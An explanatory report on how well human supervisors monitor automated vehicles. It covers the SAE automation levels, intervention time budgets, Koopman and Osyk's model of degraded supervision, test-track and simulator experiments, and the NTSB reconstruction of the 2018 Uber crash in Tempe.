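# Human Oversight of Autonomous Vehicles: Attention and the Timing of Intervention as Systems Improve

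## Who supervises an automated vehicle, and what the job involves

An automated vehicle is a car, van or truck in which software does some or all of the driving. A computer steers, brakes and accelerates using data from sensors such as cameras and radar. People still oversee these vehicles. Some sit behind the wheel of their own car and watch the road while the car steers itself. Companies pay others to ride in vehicles under development, or to help cars with nobody at the wheel from an office that may be several states away. A supervisor, in this broad sense, is anyone, whether in the vehicle or elsewhere, whose job is to notice or resolve what the driving system handles badly. The job exists because driving systems make mistakes. It gets harder in some respects as mistakes become rarer, because people watch less closely and practise less.

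### Who must be watching, and when

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels by how the person and the system divide the work. SAE International is an engineering association, and its levels are descriptive, with no legal force of their own.

At Level 0 the person does all the driving, though the car may sound a warning or brake in an emergency. A Level 1 system controls either steering or speed. A Level 2 system (partial automation) controls both but recognises only some of what happens on the road, so the driver must watch the system at all times. The instruction to drivers in SAE's public chart, printed in the magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), is "You must constantly supervise these support features." A Level 3 system (conditional automation)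 does all the driving within set conditions, such as a traffic jam on a motorway. The driver may look away but must take over when asked. A Level 4 system (high automation) also drives only within set conditions, but it must reach a safe stop by itself if it cannot go on. A Level 5 system does all the driving without such conditions.

The duty to watch therefore ends between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 3, the person must still be "receptive", which SAE International explains by noting that a person can hear a telephone ring without having monitored it. Regulators draw the line in much the same place. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the first global rules for automated driving systems were adopted in June 2026. These rules do not cover assisted driving, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*. A separate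 text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), covers systems that assist a driver who stays in charge.

A level records what the manufacturer intends, and no test can establish it. A Level 3 driver who has fallen asleep is still classed as ready to take over. A prototype designed for Level 4 is classed as Level 4 even while a paid operator has to watch it as closely as a Level 2 driver would. The level describes the division of labour in the finished product, which may differ from the one on the road today. The scheme has drawn criticism, and *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a journal article, covers its evolution and its critics. The scheme is still the common reference, and the US crash investigator's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2026) takes its definitions of Level 4 and remote assistance from the 2021 edition.

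### Five supervising jobs

| Supervisor | Duty | How trouble comes to the person's notice | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner using partial automation | Watch the road constantly and correct the system | The person sees it | The error continues, though some cars brake to a stop if the driver seems absent |
| Test operator | Watch constantly and intervene when the system errs | The person sees it | The error continues unless some other safety system acts |
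| Driver on call (conditional automation) | Stay awake, in the seat and able to drive | A takeover request, or an obvious fault such as a burst tyre | The car may stop in its lane |
| Remote assistant | Give information or advice | The vehicle sends a request | The vehicle stays stopped or finds a place to stop |
| Remote driver | Steer, brake and accelerate from a distance | Video and data, after a delay | Nobody is driving, unless the vehicle has its own means of stopping |

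The driver on call has the least settled duty, because how ready they can be depends on what else they are doing. The definition in *Fallback user* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, allows for this by requiring the user to be able to step in within a time that suits the activities the system permits. Someone answering a message would need a different amount of warning from someone watching a film.

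A remote driver drives the vehicle in real time and can overrule the automated system, whereas a remote assistant leaves all the steering and braking to the system. In one of SAE International's examples, a driverless car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. Safety still depends on the assistant's judgement, because a wrong answer could cause the car to hit a solid object.

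The last column of the table concerns the minimal risk condition, engineers' term for the stable stopped state a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue safely. The person is generally responsible for reaching this state up to Level 3, and the system is responsible at Level 4. The term suggests more safety than it guarantees, because SAE International allows the vehicle to stop in its current path, which on a motorway means a live lane. In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal on guidance for the UN rules, SAE proposes a stricter requirement, that a vehicle must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules after leaving its set conditions.

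### How an intervention uses up time

In any intervention, the supervisor notices a problem, understands it, decides what to do and acts, and then the vehicle responds. All five steps have to fit within the time budget, which is the time between the first visible sign of trouble, or a takeover request, and the moment when harm can no longer be avoided.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h, or 67 mph) when a stationary truck comes into view 150 metres ahead. The driving system has not detected the truck, and braking is the only way to avoid a collision. If full braking slows the car by 7 metres per second every second, the car needs 30² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 64 metres, to stop. Braking must therefore begin within the first 86 metres, which gives a total time budget of 2.9 seconds. The figures here and in the table are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for an alert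 person.

| Step | Time (seconds) | Distance covered (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the truck | 0.5 | 15 |
| Understand that the car is not slowing for it | 0.5 | 15 |
| Decide to brake | 0.2 | 6 |
| Move a foot to the pedal and press | 0.3 | 9 |
| Brakes take hold | 0.2 | 6 |
| Total | 1.7 | 51 |

The alert supervisor has 1.2 seconds to spare and stops about 35 metres short of the truck. If the same person spends the first two seconds looking at a screen, full braking begins only 39 metres from the truck and the car hits it at about 68 km/h, even though every step takes as long as before.

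Trust can reduce the time available to intervene even when the supervisor is watching the road. A supervisor who has seen the car brake for stopped traffic many times has good reason to wait and see whether it will do so again. If the car normally starts braking 100 metres from the traffic, the supervisor cannot see that anything is wrong until 1.7 seconds have passed. Deciding, pressing the pedal and waiting for the brakes to respond takes another 0.7 seconds, which leaves half a second to spare.

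A remote driver also loses time to latency, the delay in sending data between vehicle and supervisor. The picture reaches the driver late and the driver's command reaches the vehicle late, and at this speed the vehicle travels three metres every tenth of a second. A takeover request can prompt a driver to start responding earlier, but a driver who was reading must first work out what is happening on the road, and the time that takes varies widely.

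### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known account of why such jobs go wrong, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), predates the cars and deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove that person from the system, but they can automate only what they know how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, and must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

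Taking over requires physical skill, which deteriorates without use, especially its fine timing. Bainbridge wrote that an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner, over-correcting until the process swings back and forth. How quickly this skill decay affects pilots and drivers is an empirical question. Knowledge fades too, because people easily recall only what they use often. A takeover usually comes when something has already gone wrong, so it demands more skill than ordinary operation. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which the next generation of operators would not have.

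Operators also need a current picture of the process, which takes time to form. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Researchers now call this picture situation awareness, a grasp of what is happening nearby and what is likely to happen next. A driver who stops following the road loses it, and has only seconds to recover it when called back to the wheel. Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, suggest that people should have less authority to take control the longer the system has been running, which is a problem for any design that relies on the same person as its backup.

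Bainbridge thought that when watching for something rare, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She drew on the psychologist Norman Mackworth, whose experiments imitated the work of wartime radar operators. Cabrall, Eriksson and de Winter (2018) recount in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* that Mackworth's subjects detected less as time on the task went on, despite their instructions and motivation. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. The half-hour figure should not be applied directly to driving, since a road gives the eyes plenty to do. But the supervisor has to notice errors by the driving system, and these may be as rare as blips on a radar screen.

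An alarm can alert an inattentive operator, but somebody still has to notice if the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure attention either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. By contrast, the owner of a partially automated car typically has an ordinary driving licence and a manual to read.

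Unlike most drivers, some of the plant operators Bainbridge described had several minutes to work out what was happening, and they worked at the job full time. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she thought the response must be automatic, and that if this was impossible and failure would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built. She saw automatic shutdown as the straightforward answer wherever stopping is simple and cheap. A car can stop far more easily than an aircraft in flight, and Level 4 systems, unlike Level 2 systems, use automatic stopping as their fallback.

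### Trust and overreliance

Bainbridge expected operators to monitor a system poorly once it had worked acceptably for a long time. The later term for this is overreliance, which means depending on automation more than its reliability warrants and therefore monitoring it too little. The usual prescription is calibrated trust, or trust that matches the system's actual reliability in the current conditions. Calibration helps a driver who wrongly believes the car's sensors work in fog. It helps less when a driver correctly believes the car will make one dangerous error this year, because that belief gives very little reason to watch during any particular minute.

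Some researchers conclude that the supervising role should not exist. Cabrall and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which Banks and co-workers analysed on-road video of people using Tesla's Level 2 system, Autopilot, and found signs of complacency and over-trust. Banks and co-workers judged that only two roles fully protect the person, driving and not driving. Fewer than about 5% of the studies that Cabrall and colleagues surveyed proposed avoiding the supervising role, while around 70% or more proposed supporting the supervisor's understanding or making better use of information from the task and the surroundings.

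### Silent failures and takeover requests

How much the supervisor's attention matters depends on whether the system signals a problem. A takeover request tells the driver to resume control. SAE International, which calls it a "request to intervene", expects a Level 3 system to keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards. The driver has to hear the signal, look up and take over. A silent failure is an error that the system does not detect or signal, so the supervisor has to notice it unprompted. Whether they do depends on where they are looking.

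Silent failures are an expected part of Level 2 design, because the system cannot recognise some events. Level 3 is meant to replace them with requests for the driver to take over, but a system can only report problems it detects. If it mistakes a truck for open road, it makes no request. SAE International expects the Level 3 driver to notice some faults without a request, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to one side, but a perception error produces no such physical cue. Because the driver is allowed to look away and the system is responsible for checking its own performance, nobody is responsible for catching perception errors that the system misses.

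A warning can also come too late to give the driver any time to prepare. In another of SAE's examples, a camera fails in a Level 1 steering system, which displays a message and switches off at the same moment. The driver knows at once what has happened and must steer immediately.

In a 2019 driving simulator experiment that Merat and Louw describe, Louw and co-workers tested silent failures, in which the automation fails without warning. Each driver made two trips, with a silent failure on both. On one trip, drivers had to read message signs along the road, which kept them looking toward it. On the other, they also did a visual search task on a screen near the gear lever, as a Level 3 driver might. With the search task, they took longer to regain control and strayed out of the lane more often, and their gaze moved erratically after the failure, apparently in search of information from both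 the road and the dashboard. The comparison isolates the effect of looking away when there is no takeover request, but a simulator carries no real danger, so the size of that effect on a public road is uncertain.

Remote assistants depend even more heavily on requests, because their work begins when the system meets a situation it cannot manage, such as roadworks it cannot find a way round. If the system misinterprets a scene without detecting a problem, it sends no request, and the assistant has no reason to look.

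## Why rarer failures are harder to catch: a model and the experiments that test it

Removing faults from a driving system can sometimes make it more dangerous to test on public roads. In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) present a model of how this could happen. The paper is mainly about test operators, though they suggest that a similar analysis could apply to highly capable cars sold to the public. They treat the vehicle and its supervisor as one system, which does harm when the automation fails dangerously and the supervisor does not correct the failure. In the model, as Bainbridge expected, the supervisor becomes less dependable as the automation improves.

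### Five regions of failure frequency

Koopman and Osyk divide the path from a barely working system to a nearly perfect one into five regions.

| How often the system fails | What the supervisor probably does | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Constantly, for example by steering off the road every few seconds | Ends the test | The vehicle should not be on a public road at all |
| 2. Fairly often, though it works or errs harmlessly most of the time | Stays alert, because another failure is likely within seconds or minutes | A wrong response, and eventually fatigue |
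| 3. Infrequently | Loses focus and loses track of the road | A late or wrong response to failures that are still fairly common |
| 4. Very infrequently, and the system detects most of its own failures | Disengages, but can respond to a warning | A warning that comes too late |
| 5. Almost never | Has nothing to do | The system may be less reliable than everyone believes |

The supervisor's chance of failing probably rises all the way down the table, but the danger peaks in the third region. Failures there are common enough to cause crashes but too rare to keep the supervisor alert. Koopman and Osyk call this region the "valley of degraded supervision". A system leaves the valley when its failures become so rare, or its warnings so dependable, that even a distracted supervisor is good enough.

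As the software matures and a system enters the third region, Koopman and Osyk recommend checking operators' vigilance more closely and training them continually. Uber, whose test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, had instead cut its crews from two people to one, according to Green in *Death By Uber 3*. Koopman and Osyk also want developers to write a safety case, a structured argument that the testing is safe enough. It would have to show that the operator is alert and handles failures adequately, and that the failures are of a kind and frequency that a person can supervise.

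### When a better system does more harm

Let f be the rate of dangerous failures per mile, and let q be the chance that the supervisor misses or mishandles one. Because q depends on how often the system fails, it is written q(f). Then

harm rate = f × q(f)

A supervisor can fail by reacting too late or by reacting wrongly. If a supervisor reacts too late to 10% of failures and wrongly to 10% of the rest, q is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.19.

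Suppose engineers improve a system so that its failure rate falls from f₁ to f₂, while the supervisor's chance of failing rises from q₁ to q₂. Harm falls only if f₂ × q₂ is less than f₁ × q₁. Rearranging gives the condition for progress:

q₂ ÷ q₁ < f₁ ÷ f₂

A lower failure rate helps only if q rises by a smaller factor than f falls. For example, a 1% cut in failures helps only if it raises q by less than about 1%. The following example uses invented numbers.

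| | Early system | Improved system | Mature system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles between dangerous failures | 100 | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Chance that the supervisor fails (q) | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Dangerous failures per million miles | 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Failures left uncorrected per million miles | 10 | 20 | 0.09 |

The improved system fails a hundred times less often than the early one, but its supervisors are 200 times more likely to fail, so harm doubles. The mature system fails a thousand times less often than the improved one, while q can only rise from 0.2 to 0.9, a factor of 4.5, so harm falls by a factor of more than 200.

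The valley must end because q is a probability and cannot exceed 1. The early system does harm once every 100,000 miles, so a system that fails less often than that must be safer per mile, even if its supervisor never intervenes. Better supervision could also remove the valley. Training that halved the failure rate of the improved system's supervisors, to one in ten, would make that system as safe as the early one.

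These are rates per mile, and companies tend to drive more as they gain confidence. If a company drove a million miles with the early system and ten million with the improved one, its uncorrected failures would rise from 10 to 200.

Koopman and Osyk's curves are hypothetical, drawn to illustrate the argument rather than fitted to measurements. In one, supervision weakens enough that the test vehicle is temporarily less safe than an ordinary car with a human driver. In the other, supervision remains effective enough to keep the test vehicle acceptably safe throughout. The model shows that a temporary drop in safety is possible, but only data on real supervisors can show whether it happens and how large it is.

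A single value of f also hides differences between kinds of failure. Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagines a car that stops at only half of all stop signs. Its driver will be ready to brake at every one. If the car stops at 999 signs in a row, hardly anyone will be ready when it drives through the thousandth. Koopman expects drivers to learn how closely to watch each feature separately, so that someone whose car handles motorway exits badly watches the exits and stops watching the traffic lights. On this view, a car that stops at most red lights may be more dangerous than one that stops at none, because the driver of the second car knows they always have to brake.

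### What a test would need

A direct test would assign drivers at random to systems that fail at different rates, give them time to get used to the car, and count the failures they missed. This would be slow. At 50 miles per hour, a driver whose car fails once in 10,000 miles would spend 200 hours at the wheel for each failure, and each failure would yield a single result, caught or missed. To save time, experimenters have mostly let people briefly supervise a system that works well, then made it fail once.

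### Half an hour of good driving, then an obstacle

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom worked on driving automation or as test drivers. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that drove itself round a rural test track in Sweden, following another car at up to 70 km/h with no other traffic. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved out of the lane, revealing an obstacle about 60 metres ahead, either a filled rubbish bag or an inflatable model of a stationary car.

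The drivers had about three seconds before the car reached the obstacle. Braking as hard as in the earlier truck example, the car needed about 27 metres to stop, so drivers who relied on the brakes had to start braking within about 1.7 seconds. Those who steered round the obstacle had a little longer. The drivers could also have seen the obstacle earlier, because it came briefly into view about 11 seconds before the car reached it.

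In the first experiment, 30 drivers received brief instructions to supervise, and the car stopped by itself in front of the obstacle. Six drivers steered, only one of them before the car began to brake. During the half-hour, all 30 took their eyes off the road at least once for more than two seconds, and 11 for more than eight seconds. One was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The other two experiments addressed this inattention, and in both the car did not respond to the obstacle. In the second experiment, 16 drivers read a two-page manual that stressed their responsibility, and they received a warning if they looked away for too long. The 60 drivers in the third experiment also had half an hour of training with videos, which included the case of an object in the road that the car would not detect. Half of them had to keep their hands on the wheel. The table combines figures from Victor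 and colleagues with the breakdown in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), a reanalysis of the same 76 drivers.

| Experiment and obstacle | Hands on wheel required | Drivers | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, bag | No | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Third, bag | No | 15 | 4 (27%) |
| Third, model car | No | 15 | 3 (20%) |
| Third, bag | Yes | 15 | 4 (27%) |
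| Third, model car | Yes | 15 | 5 (33%) |
| Total | | 76 | 21 (28%) |

The reminders improved attention. In the second experiment nobody looked away for more than eight seconds, and all but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road for the whole of the last two seconds before the obstacle. More than a quarter of the drivers still hit it. Those who crashed usually explained that they had trusted the car to deal with the obstacle, or had realised too late that it would not. The researchers concluded that a supervisor needs to understand that action is necessary, and that looking at the hazard does not guarantee this.

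Attention during the rest of the drive still mattered. Pipkorn and colleagues report a further analysis, by Tivesten and co-workers in 2019, of where the drivers looked over the whole half-hour. About 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead. Drivers who responded slowly to the reminders or stared fixedly ahead were also more likely to crash. A system that checks only whether the driver's eyes are on the road would classify that stare as attentive.

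The second experiment included an earlier error. After 15 minutes the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. When the bag appeared 15 minutes later, five of the 16 crashed, so one visible mistake had not put everyone on guard. But the drift may have taught drivers that the car would correct itself, because it steered back if they did not intervene.

The 28% figure may be too high or too low for real roads. It may be too high because a bag on a closed track is not frightening, and two of the five drivers who crashed in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. But the drivers also knew they were in a study, had researchers sitting behind them and had used the automation for only half an hour, all of which could make the figure too low. The experiments had no comparison group driving by hand, so they do not show how many drivers would have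 hit the same obstacle without automation.

### Hands on the wheel did not prevent crashes

Many cars with partial automation check that the driver is holding the wheel, on the reasoning that a driver who is touching the controls is more involved and can act sooner. In the third experiment, nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not have to. Of the drivers who had to hold the wheel, 28 had their hands on it well before the obstacle came into view, but the group did not steer any earlier. The median driver in this group began steering 1.31 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.58 seconds in the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

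Holding the wheel did not prevent crashes in the experiment, but there were too few drivers to rule out a moderate benefit. A standard 95% confidence interval for the difference in crash rates runs from about 16 percentage points fewer crashes with hands on the wheel to 29 points more.

The result may also depend on the type of failure. Here the car kept going straight when it should have swerved or stopped, so the driver felt nothing through the wheel. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a driver holding the wheel might resist by reflex if the car suddenly steered the wrong way. They also cite a 2017 study by Llaneras and colleagues in which the system required drivers to hold the wheel only if they had ignored reminders to watch the road. More of those drivers then intervened successfully when the car silently drifted out of its lane. Holding the wheel could also make it harder to use a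 phone.

### Seeing the hazard and waiting for the car

Pipkorn and colleagues used the videos to time when each driver first showed surprise, touched the wheel and began to steer. They compared the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle with the 26 who reported low trust. Both groups typically reacted to the first glimpse of the obstacle, more than seven seconds before reaching it. The low-trust drivers began steering 1.91 seconds before the obstacle, and the high-trust drivers 1.10 seconds before. At 70 km/h, the car travels about 16 metres during that 0.8-second delay.

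All 21 drivers who crashed came from the high-trust group. About half of them had not begun to steer by the time they hit the obstacle, and none had braked. Every driver who avoided it was steering at least a second before reaching it. Another 25 high-trust drivers got past safely, so trust alone does not explain the crashes. These 25 tended to show surprise earlier than the drivers who crashed, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

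A weakness of the trust ratings is that drivers gave them after the event. Someone who has just had to swerve round a rubbish bag has good reason to say they did not trust the car to avoid it.

Pipkorn and colleagues offer an explanation for the delay. As a car approaches an object, the object's image on the driver's eye grows. The driver constantly predicts how fast it should grow, and acts when it grows faster than predicted. A driver who expects the car to brake will tolerate more growth before reacting. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and co-workers, which compared ordinary cruise control with adaptive cruise control, a system that normally slows for traffic. When the car ahead braked and the adaptive system failed without warning, drivers using it braked later than those using ordinary cruise control, who had known throughout that they would have to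 brake themselves.

The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* fits this account. Its drivers took their first evasive action later with partial automation than when driving by hand, and came closer to a collision. The only evidence that they were slower to look at the hazards was one isolated result, which the researchers suspected was a false positive. If this pattern is general, a system that monitors drivers' eyes will miss part of the problem, because a driver who is waiting for the car to act looks the same as one who is about to act.

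### Perfect braking, then a miss

The Volvo drivers all used a car that drove well, so the experiments could not show whether a worse car would have kept them more alert. Research on automatic braking comes closer to testing this. Engineers have to choose how sensitive to make such a system, because a very sensitive one will brake for pedestrians who don't intend to cross, and a less sensitive one will miss some who do cross.

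Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?*, had 48 people drive through a simulated suburb with a system that missed some hazards, one that gave false alarms or one that worked perfectly. The system then failed in a way that could have killed someone. Drivers whose system had missed hazards were more vigilant and coped better with the dangerous failure. According to Green, these drivers kept avoiding collisions, while most of those who had seen only perfect braking hit a pedestrian. The paper describes the vehicle as Level 3, but its drivers had to monitor the system for failures, which is the driver's job at Level 2.

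In an earlier simulator experiment by the same group, each driver had nine encounters with the system before the dangerous one. Drivers who had learned to expect misses were better at avoiding the pedestrian than those who had experienced perfect performance or false alarms. The false-alarm result suggests that experiencing system errors is not enough to keep supervisors alert, and that practice helps when the errors require them to act.

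This is the most direct support for the claim that q rises as failures become rarer. It also shows that q depends on all the errors a driver experiences, whereas f includes only the dangerous ones. An engineer who removed only the harmless misses would therefore raise q and leave f unchanged. Deliberately leaving misses in a car would be hard to defend, though, because the next one might be dangerous. The experiments were small and short. If the 48 participants were split evenly, each reliability group had only 16 people, and nine encounters in a simulator are very different from a year of commuting.

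Green cites Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) as a similar demonstration, but their experiment varied what drivers were told rather than the system's reliability. Forty people read information designed to either raise or lower their trust in the system, then took a 17-minute simulated motorway drive with conditional automation. The high-trust group looked at the road less. When they had to take over to avoid a collision, they took 1.15 seconds longer on average. Six of them hit the obstacle, compared with none in the low-trust group.

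The researchers changed the drivers' trust before the drive, so the crash could not have influenced their attitudes, as it could have in the Volvo study. The result supports the view that trust causes late responses. Advertising could therefore raise q without any change to the car.

### More automation is different from rarer failure

Researchers often cite a meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) to support the claim that better automation makes worse supervisors. Across 18 studies from aviation, process control and other supervisory work, more automation improved routine performance but reduced people's awareness of the situation and made it harder for them to recover when the automation failed.

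The meta-analysis by Onnasch and co-workers compared degrees of automation, meaning how much of the job the machine does, while Koopman and Osyk's model concerns how often the machine fails. The two often change together, since a company that improves its software also gives it more to do. They are separate causes, though, because a car could control both its steering and its speed and do both badly. The meta-analysis therefore supports the model only indirectly. Fu and colleagues varied both factors in the same experiment. More automation made drivers perform worse whether the braking system tended toward misses, false alarms or neither.

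Other driving studies have found smaller effects. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020), a Chalmers University of Technology thesis, reviews experiments that compared adaptive cruise control alone with cruise control plus automatic steering. Strand and co-workers (2014) found that drivers responded worse to a failure with the more automated system, but Larsson and co-workers (2014) and Young and Stanton (2007) found little or no difference. All of these experiments took place in driving simulators.

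### The same track with a warning

Pipkorn's thesis covers two test-track experiments. One is the Volvo obstacle study already described, so its crashes should not be counted twice. In the other, drivers used automation that did not need supervision. They received a takeover request five or six seconds before the car ahead changed lanes and revealed roadworks. Every driver took back control without a collision and drove through the roadworks about as well as after a period of manual driving. The length of the automated drive made little difference, though no drive lasted longer than 15 minutes.

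This contrasts with simulator studies in which people drove worse after a takeover request than they did in manual driving. Pipkorn thinks the most likely reason for the difference is that, in many of those studies, the request came at the same moment as the hazard. The manual drivers could respond immediately because they were already looking at the road and holding the wheel. The drivers taking over from automation first had to put something down, look up and find the controls. This delay may explain some of the apparent harm from automation. When the request came before the hazard, drivers had finished these steps by the time they saw the hazard.

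The two track experiments do not isolate the effect of a warning, because they also differed in the obstacle, the length of the drive and the driver's role. Pipkorn planned to repeat the original obstacle scenario with a warning, which would isolate the effect much better. Still, the results are consistent with the fourth region of Koopman and Osyk's model, where a disengaged supervisor can cope if the system detects its own failures early enough.

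How much warnings help depends on the share of failures the system detects. Suppose it gives good warning of 90% of failures, drivers mishandle only 2% of those, and they miss 28% of the silent ones, as on the Volvo track. Overall q is then 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.28, or about 0.046, which is about a sixth of the figure without warnings. Silent failures are only a tenth of all failures, but they now account for about 60% of those that drivers mishandle. Drivers who have learned to rely on warnings may also miss more than 28% of silent failures.

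### Newer experiments

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a simulator experiment in which a partially automated car steers toward a motorcycle without warning, and the driver must intervene to prevent a collision. The researchers told participants in advance that the system was still in development and might cause collisions, and the failure occurred in every automated trial. These conditions match Koopman and Osyk's second region, where people expect trouble. The experiment can therefore show how drivers deal with a failure they have reason to anticipate, but it provides little evidence about the effect of rarity.

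*From Awareness to Intent* (2026) concerns displays that show drivers which hazards the car has detected and where it plans to go. A pedestrian with no marker on the display, or a planned path that runs through an obstacle, would reveal an error before the car acted on it. Such displays address the cause that Victor and colleagues identified, since their drivers could see the obstacle but wrongly predicted what the car would do. But drivers need time to look at the display and interpret it, and they may stop paying attention to one that has matched the road for months.

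### Putting a measured number into the model

None of these experiments measured q at several failure rates over a long period, so the shape of Koopman and Osyk's curve is unknown. But if supervisors already miss 28% of failures after half an hour of mostly good driving, as in the Volvo experiment, q can rise by a factor of at most 3.6 before it reaches 1. Any further improvement that cuts dangerous failures by more than that must reduce harm per mile. The period when a better system does more harm would then come early in development, before the car can reliably complete an ordinary trip. This holds only for sudden failures like the one on the track. Supervisors probably catch more of the failures that develop slowly, so q has more room to rise as those failures become rarer.

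Harm can fall and still be higher than in ordinary driving. Victor and colleagues cite a Swedish estimate of one crash with severe or fatal injuries per 39.1 million kilometres driven. If supervisors missed 28% of dangerous failures and every miss caused such a crash, the system would have to drive about 11 million kilometres between dangerous failures to match that rate. Many missed failures would do less damage, so the requirement is lower. But a supervisor who misses 28% of failures reduces harm only by a factor of 3.6, and any further reduction has to come from the driving system.

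## The Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, 2018

Paid test operators do much the same job on public roads as the Volvo drivers did on a closed track. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving at about 70 km/h, and the test operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat alone at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's sensor logs and cabin video of Vasquez. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash to within fractions of a second.

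### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down toward the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; classified as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar (a laser sensor) registers an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
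| 2.6 | Classified as a bicycle, at first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; too late to steer round it; the system holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
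| 0.02 | Disengages because the operator has taken the wheel | Steers left |
| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at 63 km/h (39 mph) | |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The police put the moment she looked up at half a second before the crash, slightly later than the NTSB did (Sperling, 2018, *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu Before Fatal Self-Driving*).

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software could not correctly predict her path. It predicted an object's path from its type and its earlier positions, and it discarded the earlier positions whenever the type changed. Although Herzberg had been walking steadily across the road, the software therefore treated her as a new object with no history each time it relabeled her. The labels themselves also led to wrong predictions. The software assumed that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the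 lane. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber's engineers built in the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very sudden increase in braking, the software waited for a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. If the danger remained afterwards and braking up to the car's limit would prevent the collision, the car braked up to that limit. In the most urgent cases, where this would not prevent the collision, the car sounded an alert and slowed only gently.

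Removing the delay alone would not have saved Herzberg. Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her when the software detected the emergency. Instant full braking could have stopped the car in about 21 metres, but Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. Within that limit, braking immediately would have cut the impact speed only to about 56 km/h.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the test software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations the slower car gave her time to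 walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h.

### What an attentive operator could have done

The car was leaving a bend when it detected Herzberg, and even an attentive driver might not have looked toward her there. It reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from the crash site. The NTSB calculated that the car would have stopped in time if full braking had begun within 1.9 seconds of that point. This figure is cautious because the NTSB appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the time available, as though the car kept its full speed while braking. At 20 metres per second, the car needed about 22 metres to stop, which left 52 metres, or 2.6 seconds, before full braking had to begin.

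The alert supervisor in the earlier truck example, who needed 1.7 seconds to get the brakes working, would have stopped about 18 metres short of Herzberg, with 0.9 seconds to spare. The 0.8-second delay among trusting drivers on the Volvo track would have used up nearly all of that margin. Uber's procedures also encouraged waiting, since the company expected operators to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was imminent.

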